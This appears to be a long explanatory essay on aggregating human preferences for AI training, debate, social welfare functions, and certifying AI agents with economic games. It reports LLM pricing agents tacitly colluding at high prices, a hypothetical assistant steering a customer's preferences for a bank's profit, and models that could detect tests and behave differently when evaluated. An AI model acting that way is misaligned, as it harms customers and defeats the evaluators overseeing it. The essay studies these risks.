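With a penalty of 0.1, a model that initially gave blunt and gentle answers equally often becomes blunt almost all the time, and the 40% who prefer gentle answers hardly ever get them. A model that was nearly always gentle stays mostly gentle, even though its reward model ranks blunt answers higher. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the same can happen with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The developer's settings can therefore matter as much as the raters' wishes.

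The reward model would learn the same 0.41 if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time. One style would then suit everybody, whereas with two opposed camps the AI system should probably ask users what they want. A developer can tell these cases apart by recording who made each choice and giving every rater several similar pairs of answers. Members of the two camps will pick the blunt answer nearly always or nearly never, while indifferent raters will pick it about 60% of the time.

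The comparisons also don't measure how much each group cares. If 60 people each value a blunt answer 1 point more than a gentle one, and 40 people each value it 3 points less, then when everyone gets the blunt answer, the majority gains 60 points in total and the minority loses 120.

### What 1,500 people asked for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote in their own words for a survey called PRISM. The survey asked people to imagine instructing a language model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave. One researcher read every answer and recorded which values the person asked for or rejected, using an adapted list based on Schwartz's theory. The table gives the number of people in each group for some of these values.

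| What the model should do | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Be helpful and friendly | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Adapt to the user or situation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Seem human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Have guardrails | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influence users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale emphasise that truthfulness, at 49%, was the only quality that more than a quarter of people asked for. But the answers averaged 40 words, so people may also want qualities they didn't mention, such as politeness. Outright conflict was much rarer than differences in what people mentioned, and was most visible over whether a model should seem human and how strict its guardrails should be. Some people wanted emotional support from a model that felt like a real person, while others found the idea creepy. People also disagreed about whether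 guardrails were protection from harm or censorship.

People also agree less about truthfulness than it appears. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted all sides so that they could judge for themselves, and some wanted facts that others find offensive. They would prefer different answers to a question about, say, immigration, so a single reward for truthfulness can't satisfy them all.

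Many people also attached conditions, such as no aggressive language unless the user asks for it. Raters can't express such conditions by choosing between two finished answers. These conditions could settle many disputes, including the one over blunt answers, because the model could have a default that users can change.

The results depend on how the researchers interpreted short texts. A second person coded a tenth of the answers, and agreement between the two coders was only 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and their countries included only one in Africa and two in South America. An exploratory analysis found that men were about 12 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a helpful, friendly model. If that difference is real, a developer could change which style its raters prefer by hiring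 more men.

### How a reward model counts votes

Training one reward model on many people's comparisons amounts to holding a vote. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that this training is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the options. An option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, and the option with the most points wins.

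Suppose the developer adds a third answer to the business plan, which is gentle but rambling. Of 100 raters, 60 rank the answers blunt, gentle, rambling, and 40 rank them gentle, rambling, blunt. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, the blunt answer gets 120 points, the gentle one 140 and the rambling one 40. The gentle answer wins, although 60 raters prefer the blunt one, which would have won without the third answer. A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons between each pair would predict a 58% chance that a rater prefers the gentle answer to the blunt one, but only 40% of raters do.

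Whoever selects the answers that raters compare can change the result even if the raters' preferences stay the same. A developer can check for this by leaving out some of the answers and refitting the reward model.

The same arithmetic can also produce a good compromise. If a frank but kind answer replaces the gentle one, a purely gentle answer replaces the rambling one, and the rankings otherwise stay the same, the frank but kind answer wins with 140 points. It is the first choice of 40 raters and the second choice of everyone else, and many people would consider it a better result than an answer that 40 raters like least.

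A voting rule doesn't count the preferences of people who have no vote, even when the outcome affects them. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories. Their combined answers may fairly summarise what users enjoy, but they leave out the writers who own the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the writers could have a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. Welfare economists use social welfare functions to make explicit how they weight different people's interests.

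### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Most reward models allow only for random mistakes by raters. Developers usually assume that raters follow the softmax rule, with a scale $\kappa$ that multiplies every utility. The larger $\kappa$ is, the more reliably a rater picks the better option.

A simple way to model fatigue is to let $\kappa$ fall during a session. Suppose one answer is better by 1, and a rater picks it 73% of the time when fresh ($\kappa=1$) but 62% of the time when tired ($\kappa=0.5$). A developer who pools all the choices and assumes that $\kappa$ is always 1 will estimate the gap as 0.74. This estimate still ranks the better answer higher, and the developer can correct it by fitting a separate $\kappa$ for early and late comparisons.

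Tired raters may also take shortcuts, such as choosing whichever answer sounds more confident. Suppose a careful answer is better than a confident-sounding one by 0.3, but raters add a bonus of 0.5 for a confident tone. They will choose the confident answer 55% of the time, and collecting more comparisons will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. As with position bias, the developer can measure the bonus using pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and then subtract it.

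But this assumes that tone shouldn't matter, and some users may reasonably want a confident answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe proposals to learn people's biases together with their preferences. The main difficulty they describe is that choices alone can't rule out even the absurd possibility that someone is trying to get what they want least. To separate a bias from a preference, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the answers are correct or what the rater thinks after reflection.

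### The 2019 case for social scientists

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that solving such problems requires experiments on people. By human values they meant roughly whatever leads people to choose one option over another, after reflection has corrected their choices and allowing for differences between groups. Quick comparisons can easily miss these values. Their summary for OpenAI, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), gives two examples. People's judgement of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question contains the word "morally", and people can choose inconsistently between gambles when the task is complicated.

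One method they wanted to test was debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about a question and a person decides which wins. The aim is to let people supervise systems that know more than they do. But a debater could win by appealing to the judge's prejudices, and the 2018 proposal left open whether debate would work on moral questions with a biased judge.

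The language models of 2019 were probably too weak to reveal such a problem. Irving and Askell therefore proposed experiments without AI, in which two people would debate and a third would judge. These experiments would need researchers who know how to study human judgement. If debate failed among people, developers would have a warning before relying on it. Success would be weaker evidence, because an AI debater might be much better than a person at exploiting the judge's biases.

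Results since then have been mixed. Two studies reported that one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) was more favourable, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) supports the earlier concerns about bias.

In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 proposal for a half-day workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues say that social scientists still have only a small part in this work. Two of the five organisers work at the UK AI Security Institute, and the programme covers how cognitive scientists can get funding from the institute. One of the workshop's four questions is what human feedback measures. The organisers point out that psychologists have documented distortions in people's choices for decades, but researchers have rarely applied these findings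 to ratings of open-ended text. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) gathers experts' views on how well research on people fits into AI safety and what hinders it.

### Prospect theory as a training method

Developers can also build a theory of human judgement into the training itself. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer instead of a comparison. Such ratings are cheaper and more plentiful. The method borrows the reference point from prospect theory. Its loss function is the average of $\lambda_y - v$, where

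$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if the rater liked the answer}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if the rater disliked it}\end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the change in the answer's log-probability since training began, and $z_0$ is the reference point, an estimate of the average change across the model's own answers. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve. The weight $\lambda_y$ equals $\lambda_D$ for liked answers and $\lambda_U$ for disliked ones.

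With $\beta$ at 0.1 and both weights at 1, a liked answer at the reference point has a value of 0.50. Increasing its log-probability by 10 raises the value to 0.73, and two more increases of 10 raise it to 0.88 and then 0.95. Each increase adds less value than the one before, so training soon shifts to other answers.

This formula keeps little of prospect theory. It doesn't weight probabilities, and it has no loss aversion because the default weights for liked and disliked answers are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues even recommend giving liked answers up to 1.5 times the total weight of disliked ones, except in tasks such as preventing toxic language, where avoiding bad answers is more important.

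KTO still did well against DPO. On a test of mathematical reasoning, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Removing the reference point from KTO lowered the score to 49.5%, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered it to 42.0%. In another experiment, KTO used only one answer per request. The model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 63% of the time after KTO and 60% after DPO. That difference is within the margin of error, but KTO used 72% less data.

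These results show that the shape of the curve helps, but not that raters experience answers as gains and losses. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a liked answer has little effect on training once the model gives it a very low probability. Many such answers are probably labelling mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this as one reason for KTO's success, and say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. They expect DPO to do better when the comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions.

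KTO doesn't solve the problem of the 60% and the 40%, because with its default weights it makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the minority's. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness, including the philosopher John Rawls's, which gives priority to the worst off.

Other researchers have adapted the method to models that generate images (*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, 2024) and drawn on it to make reasoning models more factual (*MR-Align*, 2025). The comparisons with DPO used only models from 2024 or earlier with at most 30 billion parameters, so they are poor evidence of which method suits the largest current models.

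### Approval and considered preference

A click or a thumbs-up shows what someone wanted at that moment, which may not be what they would want after thinking about it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems that maximise the time people spend on a platform. A user who wants to feel connected to her friends may scroll for an hour and regret it, but the platform records the hour as a success.

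Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found a small sign of the same problem in chatbot ratings. They checked 50 random conversations between PRISM participants and language models. Twelve replies contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. This was an exploratory check, not an experiment, and two cases are far too few to estimate how often this happens. But the cases show how people who want truthful answers can reward false ones without realising it.

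Whether raters catch an error depends on what they know and believe. An expert on Italian comics kept questioning a model until it made something up, while another user dismissed correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda. The expert would probably welcome a fact-check, but the other user might reject that too, so giving raters more information won't always lead them to favour accurate answers.

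An experiment could measure how much a fact-check changes people's preferences. Raters would choose between two answers, see an independent fact-check of both, and choose again. A comparison group would choose twice without the fact-check, since some people change their minds anyway. If 30% of the raters who saw the fact-check switched to the more accurate answer, compared with 10% of the comparison group, the fact-check would account for about 20 percentage points of the switching. Repeating the choice a week later would show whether the new preference lasted.

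### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some researchers think better measurement won't be enough, because preferences are the wrong thing to align AI systems with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, and that preferences change as people learn, reflect or adapt to their circumstances. For example, someone with few opportunities may stop wanting what she can't have. A system that satisfied her remaining preferences would score well without improving her life much.

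AI systems can also change what people want. Suppose the bank's savings assistant gradually persuades the nurse that she enjoys taking risks, until she prefers plan B, which earns the bank a higher fee, and then sells it to her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes their desires to suit itself.

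Edelman and colleagues add that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. If someone ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking doesn't show whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. When two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings record the disagreement but not the arguments about truth and dignity that might help to resolve it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with norms for its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it is unsure what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user and refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. The researchers argue that feedback training already works partly in this way, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they would enjoy it themselves.

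Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of values, and discuss a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. In one case, a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, rather than which outcome they prefer. This may uncover common ground between people who would vote differently on abortion. Edelman and colleagues concede that most approaches of this kind are still theoretical.

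A defender of preferences can reply that the target should be informed preferences, not clicks. The nurse could choose again after seeing what a bad year would do to her pension, and economists already exclude choices people make under the influence of addiction. Irving and Askell's definition of values includes the same correction. Edelman and colleagues respond that someone still has to decide what counts as full information or a distorting influence, and that preferences can't settle this.

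Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right about that, but their own approach depends on similar judgements. For instance, they describe a view on which values must be part of living well. A survey based on this view would leave out "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means to other ends, but a nurse with £40,000 to retire on might object. Negotiating norms also requires finding out which norms people would accept, and asking them to choose between alternatives is one of the best ways to do so. A conjoint study could ask bank customers how much return they would give up for an assistant that always discloses its fees. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat the preferences that people report as information about what matters, so the two sides disagree less about collecting preferences than about how to use them.

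Informed preferences work least well when someone's values themselves change. Suppose an assistant helps a man learn the piano, and he comes to care more about music and less about money. His later choices aren't better informed than his earlier ones, so more facts won't show which choices the assistant should follow when it manages his savings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the assistant should support changes that come from his own exploration and reflection, without steering him towards them. To apply that rule, developers would have to distinguish help from manipulation, and there is no agreed way to do that yet.

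## Giving AI systems preferences that serve a whole society

Even a developer who knew exactly what everyone wanted would have to decide what an AI system should do when helping one person leaves another worse off. Welfare economists have long studied such conflicts. Some economists now propose writing down the preferences an AI system should have, training it to have them, and testing it in economic games before anyone relies on it.

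### Externalities and the ideal of social alignment

Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference between direct and social alignment with a social network whose recommendation system keeps users engaged but also makes them more politically polarised. If the polarisation dismays the operator, the system has failed at direct alignment, because the operator gave it too narrow a goal. If the operator knows about the polarisation and keeps running the system anyway, it is directly aligned but fails at social alignment. The system behaves the same way in both cases, so we can't tell them apart without knowing what the operator wants.

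Social alignment requires someone to weigh a system's harms and benefits, including those to outsiders, and strike the balance society would choose. A system that displaces some workers may still be worth having if its benefits are large enough. Outsiders can also gain, for instance from a tool that speeds up scientific discovery.

In the ideal case, society has a complete ranking of all the relevant outcomes and controls the AI system itself. Social alignment then becomes direct alignment with society as the operator. Economists represent such a ranking with a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a score based on how well off everyone is. A utilitarian function adds up people's utilities, while a Rawlsian one takes the utility of the worst-off person:

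$$W_{\text{utilitarian}} = \sum_i u_i, \qquad W_{\text{Rawlsian}} = \min_i u_i$$

A perfectly altruistic operator could also achieve the ideal by following society's preferences. But Korinek and Balwit warn that if the operator misjudges those preferences, or if they change, the operator becomes a dictator.

### Two pricing agents and their customers

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make, and each firm has an AI agent that sets its price. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, use a demand formula under which firm $i$ sells this many units for every 100 potential customers:

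$$q_i = \frac{100}{1+e^{4(p_i-p_j)}+e^{4p_i-8}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's own price and $p_j$ is its rival's. If each agent chooses the most profitable price given the other's price, both charge $1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.93. The table adds the customers' gain, which is what they were willing to pay minus what they paid. For this formula, the gain is $25\ln(1+e^{8-4p_1}+e^{8-4p_2})$.

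| | Price equal to cost ($1.00) | Competitive price ($1.47) | Monopoly price ($1.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 99 | 94 | 73 |
| Both firms' profit | $0 | $44.6 | $67.5 |
| Customers' gain | $117.6 | $71.5 | $32.7 |
| Total | $117.6 | $116.1 | $100.2 |

When both agents charge the monopoly price of $1.93, either could raise its profit for one round from $33.7 to $41.2 by cutting its price to $1.66. The rival's profit would fall to $20.0, so it would probably cut its price too. Two agents that meet every day could learn this and keep charging $1.93 without communicating. Each would serve its owner well, but compared with competition, customers would lose $38.8 and the firms would gain only $22.9.

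If everyone's dollars count equally, the monopoly price is worse than the competitive one. It would be better only if an extra dollar for an owner counted at least 1.7 times as much as one for a customer. A Rawlsian who thinks the customers are worse off would choose the $1 price. But if the firms also had rent to pay, they would close at that price, and the customers would lose the product. Choosing well therefore requires a good prediction of each choice's consequences as well as a welfare function.

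### Why only a partial ranking remains

In practice, people disagree about what society should prefer, and voting doesn't always settle it. Suppose an AI system allocates spare hospital appointments, and three equally large groups of citizens rank three rules:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Children first |
| 2 | Longest wait first | Children first | Sickest first |
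| 3 | Children first | Sickest first | Longest wait first |

Two of the three groups rank the sickest above the longest wait, two rank the longest wait above children, and two rank children above the sickest. Every citizen's ranking is consistent, but a system that followed the majority on each pair would have cyclic preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always give a consistent result, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options solely by how people rank those two, unless one person dictates the result.

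A welfare function can avoid Arrow's result by using the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But the utilities that researchers estimate from choices have no common unit, so adding one person's to another's requires a judgement about how they compare.

Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking. If all three groups think that turning away an emergency is worse than any of the three rules, society has ranked that option last even though it can't rank the rest. They define an AI system as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that society generally agrees on. Rights often work this way, by protecting a few things and leaving other choices open. Where people disagree, they may still agree that operators should be free to choose. If they don't, governments and other institutions have to settle the conflict.

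The pricing example shows why the standard of agreement matters. The owners prefer $1.93 and the customers prefer $1.47, so the people directly affected will never be unanimous. A wider public might agree almost unanimously on a rule against price-fixing, since most people are customers far more often than they are owners. The size of the group matters too. A firm's shareholders, staff and suppliers might all want its agent to charge $1.93. The agent would then be socially aligned within the firm but not within the city where the firm sells.

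### Measuring GPT-4o before changing it

Lu and colleagues tried to give a model social preferences of their choosing. They first measured the preferences of a 2024 version of GPT-4o by having it play six versions each of the trust game, the ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The model chose for both roles and estimated what others would do. The researchers ran each version 50 times and compared the results with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

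In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o returned a partner's cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for people. People's rate varied from 15% to 50% across the six versions of the game and was generally higher when they gave up less by cooperating, while GPT-4o's rate never fell below 90%. GPT-4o predicted that 67% of others would return cooperation, well below its own rate.

To summarise these choices, the researchers borrowed the utility function from that earlier experiment, which adds a term to the Fehr-Schmidt formula:

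$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x) - \alpha E - \beta G$$

Here $\pi(x,\hat y)$ is the player's expected payoff from strategy $x$ against the behaviour $\hat y$ it expects from the other player, and $\pi(x,x)$ is what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. $E$ and $G$ are the expected amounts by which the player ends up behind and ahead. The weight $\kappa$ is called Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow.

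GPT-4o's guilt ($\beta$) was 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. Its envy ($\alpha$) was 0.04 against 0.16, and its Kantian weight was 0.05 against 0.10. In a later policy paper, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, three of the researchers (Chen, Hansen and Lu) put GPT-4o's guilt at 0.67, its envy at 0.18 and its Kantian weight at roughly zero. They cite the 2025 version of the research, which may explain why the figures differ. Both sets of estimates imply unusually strong guilt, but only the first implies that GPT-4o is less envious than people.

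Even the estimate of guilt may be misleading, because a model that always cooperates, whatever the payoffs, would also appear to have strong guilt. Lu and colleagues think GPT-4o may be following such a rule. By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in the same games.

### Turning a utility function into training data

When told to be purely self-interested, GPT-4o still returned cooperation in nearly every trial. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies, one to be self-interested (with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ all zero) and one to be Kantian (with $\kappa$ at 0.5 and the others at zero).

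Each copy learned from 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, each with written reasoning and the best strategy. The reasoning always assumed that others behave like the people in the earlier experiment, of whom 33% cooperated first, 28% returned cooperation and 11% cooperated after a defection. In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. The table compares two strategies that both begin with cooperation and answer defection with defection.

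| Response to cooperation | Expected payoff against people | Payoff if both players did this | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

A self-interested player defects because defecting earns 1.5 points more against people. A Kantian player with a weight of 0.5 cooperates because cooperating would earn 19 points more if both players did it. For 80% of the training examples, the researchers chose payoffs for which the right strategy also differed from the strategies of other types, such as a pure altruist.

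After training, they had the models play the original games and estimated the parameters again.

| | Envy α | Guilt β | Kantian weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested copy | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian copy | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The Kantian copy came close to its target weight but kept much of its guilt. The self-interested copy lost most of its guilt, but its Kantian weight rose when it should have fallen to zero.

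The training carried over poorly to the other two games. As intended, the self-interested copy never returned cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But in the trust game it returned money 55% of the time, even though keeping it always earned more. It returned the money in 77% of trials when keeping it earned 90 points and in only 33% when keeping it earned 80, the opposite of what self-interest would predict. It also refused the worst ultimatum offer every time, even though accepting would have earned it 15 points instead of 10. Lu and colleagues say a Kantian player should accept any ultimatum offer, but the Kantian copy accepted only 49% of unequal ones. The small set of examples changed the models' behaviour but didn't give them the intended utility functions.

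### Self-driving cars and safety tests

The researchers also gave the three models what they call Moral Machine dilemmas, which come from a 2016 study of attitudes to self-driving cars. When a car could save ten pedestrians by sacrificing its passenger, all three models always said it should, compared with 74% to 79% of people. The models differed more when rating, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives.

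| | With a family member in the car | With a co-worker in the car |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| Self-interested copy | 20 | 88 |
| Kantian copy | 66 | 67 |
| People (approximate) | 27 | 37 |

Lu and colleagues see the drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But the prompt told the model to imagine itself in the car in both cases, so a self-interested buyer should have wanted a car that protects its passengers. The self-interested copy rated such a car 0 when riding with a family member and 1 when riding with a co-worker. The Kantian copy's ratings were steadier, but so were GPT-4o's before any training. The data also give little support to Chen and colleagues' claim that the Kantian copy tracks human moral judgements most closely, because the closest model varied by question.

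The safety results were more striking. The model's score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers) rose from 0.22 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 for OpenAI's o1. The fine-tuned model also answered 97% of questions correctly on a test of social bias, and it fully answered 96% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 92%. Its factual accuracy hardly changed. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to Kantian training, but they don't specify which copy of the model they tested.

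A gain of that size on 100 jailbreak prompts is too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with morality. The training also taught the model to reason step by step from a set of rules, which could help it notice a harmful request. Testing both copies, and a third trained on neutral reasoning problems, would show whether the Kantian content matters.

### Do pricing agents collude?

Economists worried about collusion between algorithms before language models could set prices. Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which simpler learning algorithms arrived at high prices by themselves, and evidence that German petrol stations using pricing algorithms had higher margins. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents based on GPT-4 could also collude tacitly, sometimes at prices above the monopoly level.

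Lu and colleagues adapted that study's prompts and used the demand formula above. In each round, an agent received its recent prices and profits, its competitor's prices, and its own notes on plans and insights, then set a new price. One prompt emphasised protecting long-run profit, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices when two copies of the same model competed. The customers' loss is measured relative to the competitive price, assuming both firms always charged the average.

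| Model | Price with profit prompt | Customers' loss | Price with competition prompt | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1.84 | $32.2 | $1.53 | $5.2 |
| Self-interested copy | $1.73 | $22.9 | $1.48 | $0.2 |
| Kantian copy | $1.64 | $15.3 | $1.44 | −$3.5 (a gain) |

GPT-4o, which had seemed generous, was the worst for customers because it cooperated with a rival firm. The policy paper describes the self-interested copy as settling at the monopoly price of $1.93, but its average price in the research paper is well below that.

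The differences between models are only suggestive. Each combination of model and prompt had three runs of 300 rounds, and the averages come from the last 20 rounds of each run. Prices within a run depend on one another, so the sample for each combination is closer to three observations than to 60.

It is also doubtful that Kantian preferences lowered the prices. In a single round between two identical agents that correctly predict each other's price, the utility function used in training implies a price of

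$$p = 1+\frac{0.25}{1-(1+\kappa)s}$$

where $s$ is each firm's share of potential customers. This gives $1.47 when $\kappa$ is 0, $1.71 when it is 0.5 and $1.93 when it is 1. A Kantian agent asks what would happen if its rival charged the same price, and the answer is that both firms would earn more at a higher one. In theory, then, it should have charged more than the self-interested copy's competitive price.

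Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with a preference for outcomes that everyone could adopt. That makes sense only if "everyone" includes customers, but the training function covers only the two players. A developer who wants an agent to protect customers should explicitly add customers' losses to the utility function.

### When one assistant serves two principals

A pricing agent has only one owner, but the bank's savings assistant serves both the bank and the customer who asks for advice. In the economics of delegation, the agent usually has its own goals, so the principal must design incentives to influence it. Korinek and Balwit point out that developers can choose an AI agent's goals. Developers must still decide how much weight to give each principal.

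A researcher can measure that weight by varying how much the customer loses when the bank gains. Suppose plan B earns the bank an extra £200 in fees, and the researcher gradually raises the average amount it costs the customer. If the assistant recommends plan B half the time when it costs the customer £50, it gives the customer's money four times the weight of the bank's. If its recommendations don't fall to half until the cost reaches £400, it gives the customer's money half the weight of the bank's.

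The researcher should also vary what the customer can see, because agency problems depend on how well principals can monitor their agents. If hiding the bank's fee moves the even split from £50 to £400, the assistant protects customers much less when they can't check its advice. A third version could include an instruction from the bank to favour plan B, to show how far an operator can override the assistant's concern for customers. This matters for social alignment because the bank writes the prompt.

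### Certifying models with economic games

Chen and colleagues propose that independent evaluators use games like these to certify AI systems before deployment. The procedure would have six steps.

1. The evaluator chooses games that resemble the system's job. A pricing agent would play a repeated pricing game, a financial adviser a trust game, and a system that allocates public benefits a queueing game.
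2. The evaluator varies the payoffs, roles and wording, records the system's choices and beliefs, and estimates its preferences.
3. If its preferences need to change, the developer generates training examples from an explicit utility function.
4. The developer fine-tunes the system on these examples or steers it in some other way.
5. The evaluator tests it on safety benchmarks and in simulated markets or institutions that weren't part of the training.
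6. If it passes, the evaluator certifies it, and independent auditors continue to monitor it.

The certificate would apply only to a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools, field of use and range of decisions. Changing the model, prompt, tools or field would require new tests. Evaluators would need access to the running system but not to its code or training data. Chen and colleagues compare this to financial stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank would survive a crisis without knowing everything its managers believe.

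Developers would have a reason to take part. If a developer had disclosed information about its reward model and its certified system later caused harm, courts would presume that the developer hadn't been negligent unless someone showed otherwise. A stricter version would require insurance for high-impact systems, so that insurers would demand certification and charge more for risky behaviour.

### Four objections

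A model may recognise a famous game and play fairly because it is being tested. Chen and colleagues reply that evaluators can generate an enormous number of new payoffs, stories and settings. They add that a model reveals this behaviour if it plays fairly regardless of the payoffs. They would treat deliberate test detection like a defeat device, the illegal equipment that lowers a car's emissions only during tests.

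New variants would prevent simple memorisation, but a capable model could still detect that it is being tested and adjust its "fair" choices to the payoffs. The legal analogy is also imperfect, because engineers have to build a defeat device, while a model might learn to behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. Auditors would therefore need to compare test results with records of what the system does in use.

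Another objection is that a few parameters from a game may not predict what a system will do at work. Chen and colleagues agree that anyone can fit a simple formula to a set of choices, so they require tests outside the original games and limit the certificate to specified conditions. They also cite research in which narrow training had broad effects, both good and bad.

The evidence so far supports their caution more than their optimism. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that models' estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people's in similar experiments, but hiding the social context moved the models' choices towards maximising payoffs. In Lu's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated after a defection in 2% of trials with reworded instructions and in 95% with the instructions people had received. In the pricing game, changing the prompt moved GPT-4o's price by 31 cents,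 while the largest gap between models with the same prompt was 20 cents. A certificate for a pricing agent would mean little if the firm could rewrite the prompt the next day, so the rule about retesting is essential, though it could be expensive for firms that change their prompts every week.

Even if each system behaves well, the group may produce a bad result. Chen and colleagues give the example of the 2010 flash crash, when interactions between automated trading systems caused a market collapse that nobody had intended. They propose testing systems together. This is better than testing one chatbot with one user, but the result depends on which systems are paired. With the profit prompt, the Kantian copy charged $1.64 against another Kantian and $1.68 against the self-interested copy. Lu and colleagues think the Kantian copy's tendency to keep its price unchanged helped the other agent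 keep prices high.

The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten certified systems can form 55 pairs and 220 groups of three, counting those that include copies of the same system. Evaluators can't test every market in advance, so competition authorities would still have to watch actual prices. They may also need new rules, because laws against price-fixing agreements don't easily cover agents that coordinate prices without an agreement.

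Finally, someone has to choose the welfare standard. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit parameters let citizens, courts and regulators see the choice and dispute it. They don't claim that Kantian reasoning is the one true morality. A public board could set different standards for different uses, such as competitive prices for pricing agents and equal treatment regardless of identity for systems that allocate benefits.

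These examples are sensible because they cover matters most people already agree on, much like Korinek and Balwit's partial ranking. It would be harder to justify a required level of guilt. The human figure of 0.24 isn't necessarily right for an AI system, and few citizens could judge whether a Kantian weight should be 0.1 or 0.4. A board would get a more useful debate by publishing the effects of each setting in the simulations, such as what customers pay and what the firms earn.
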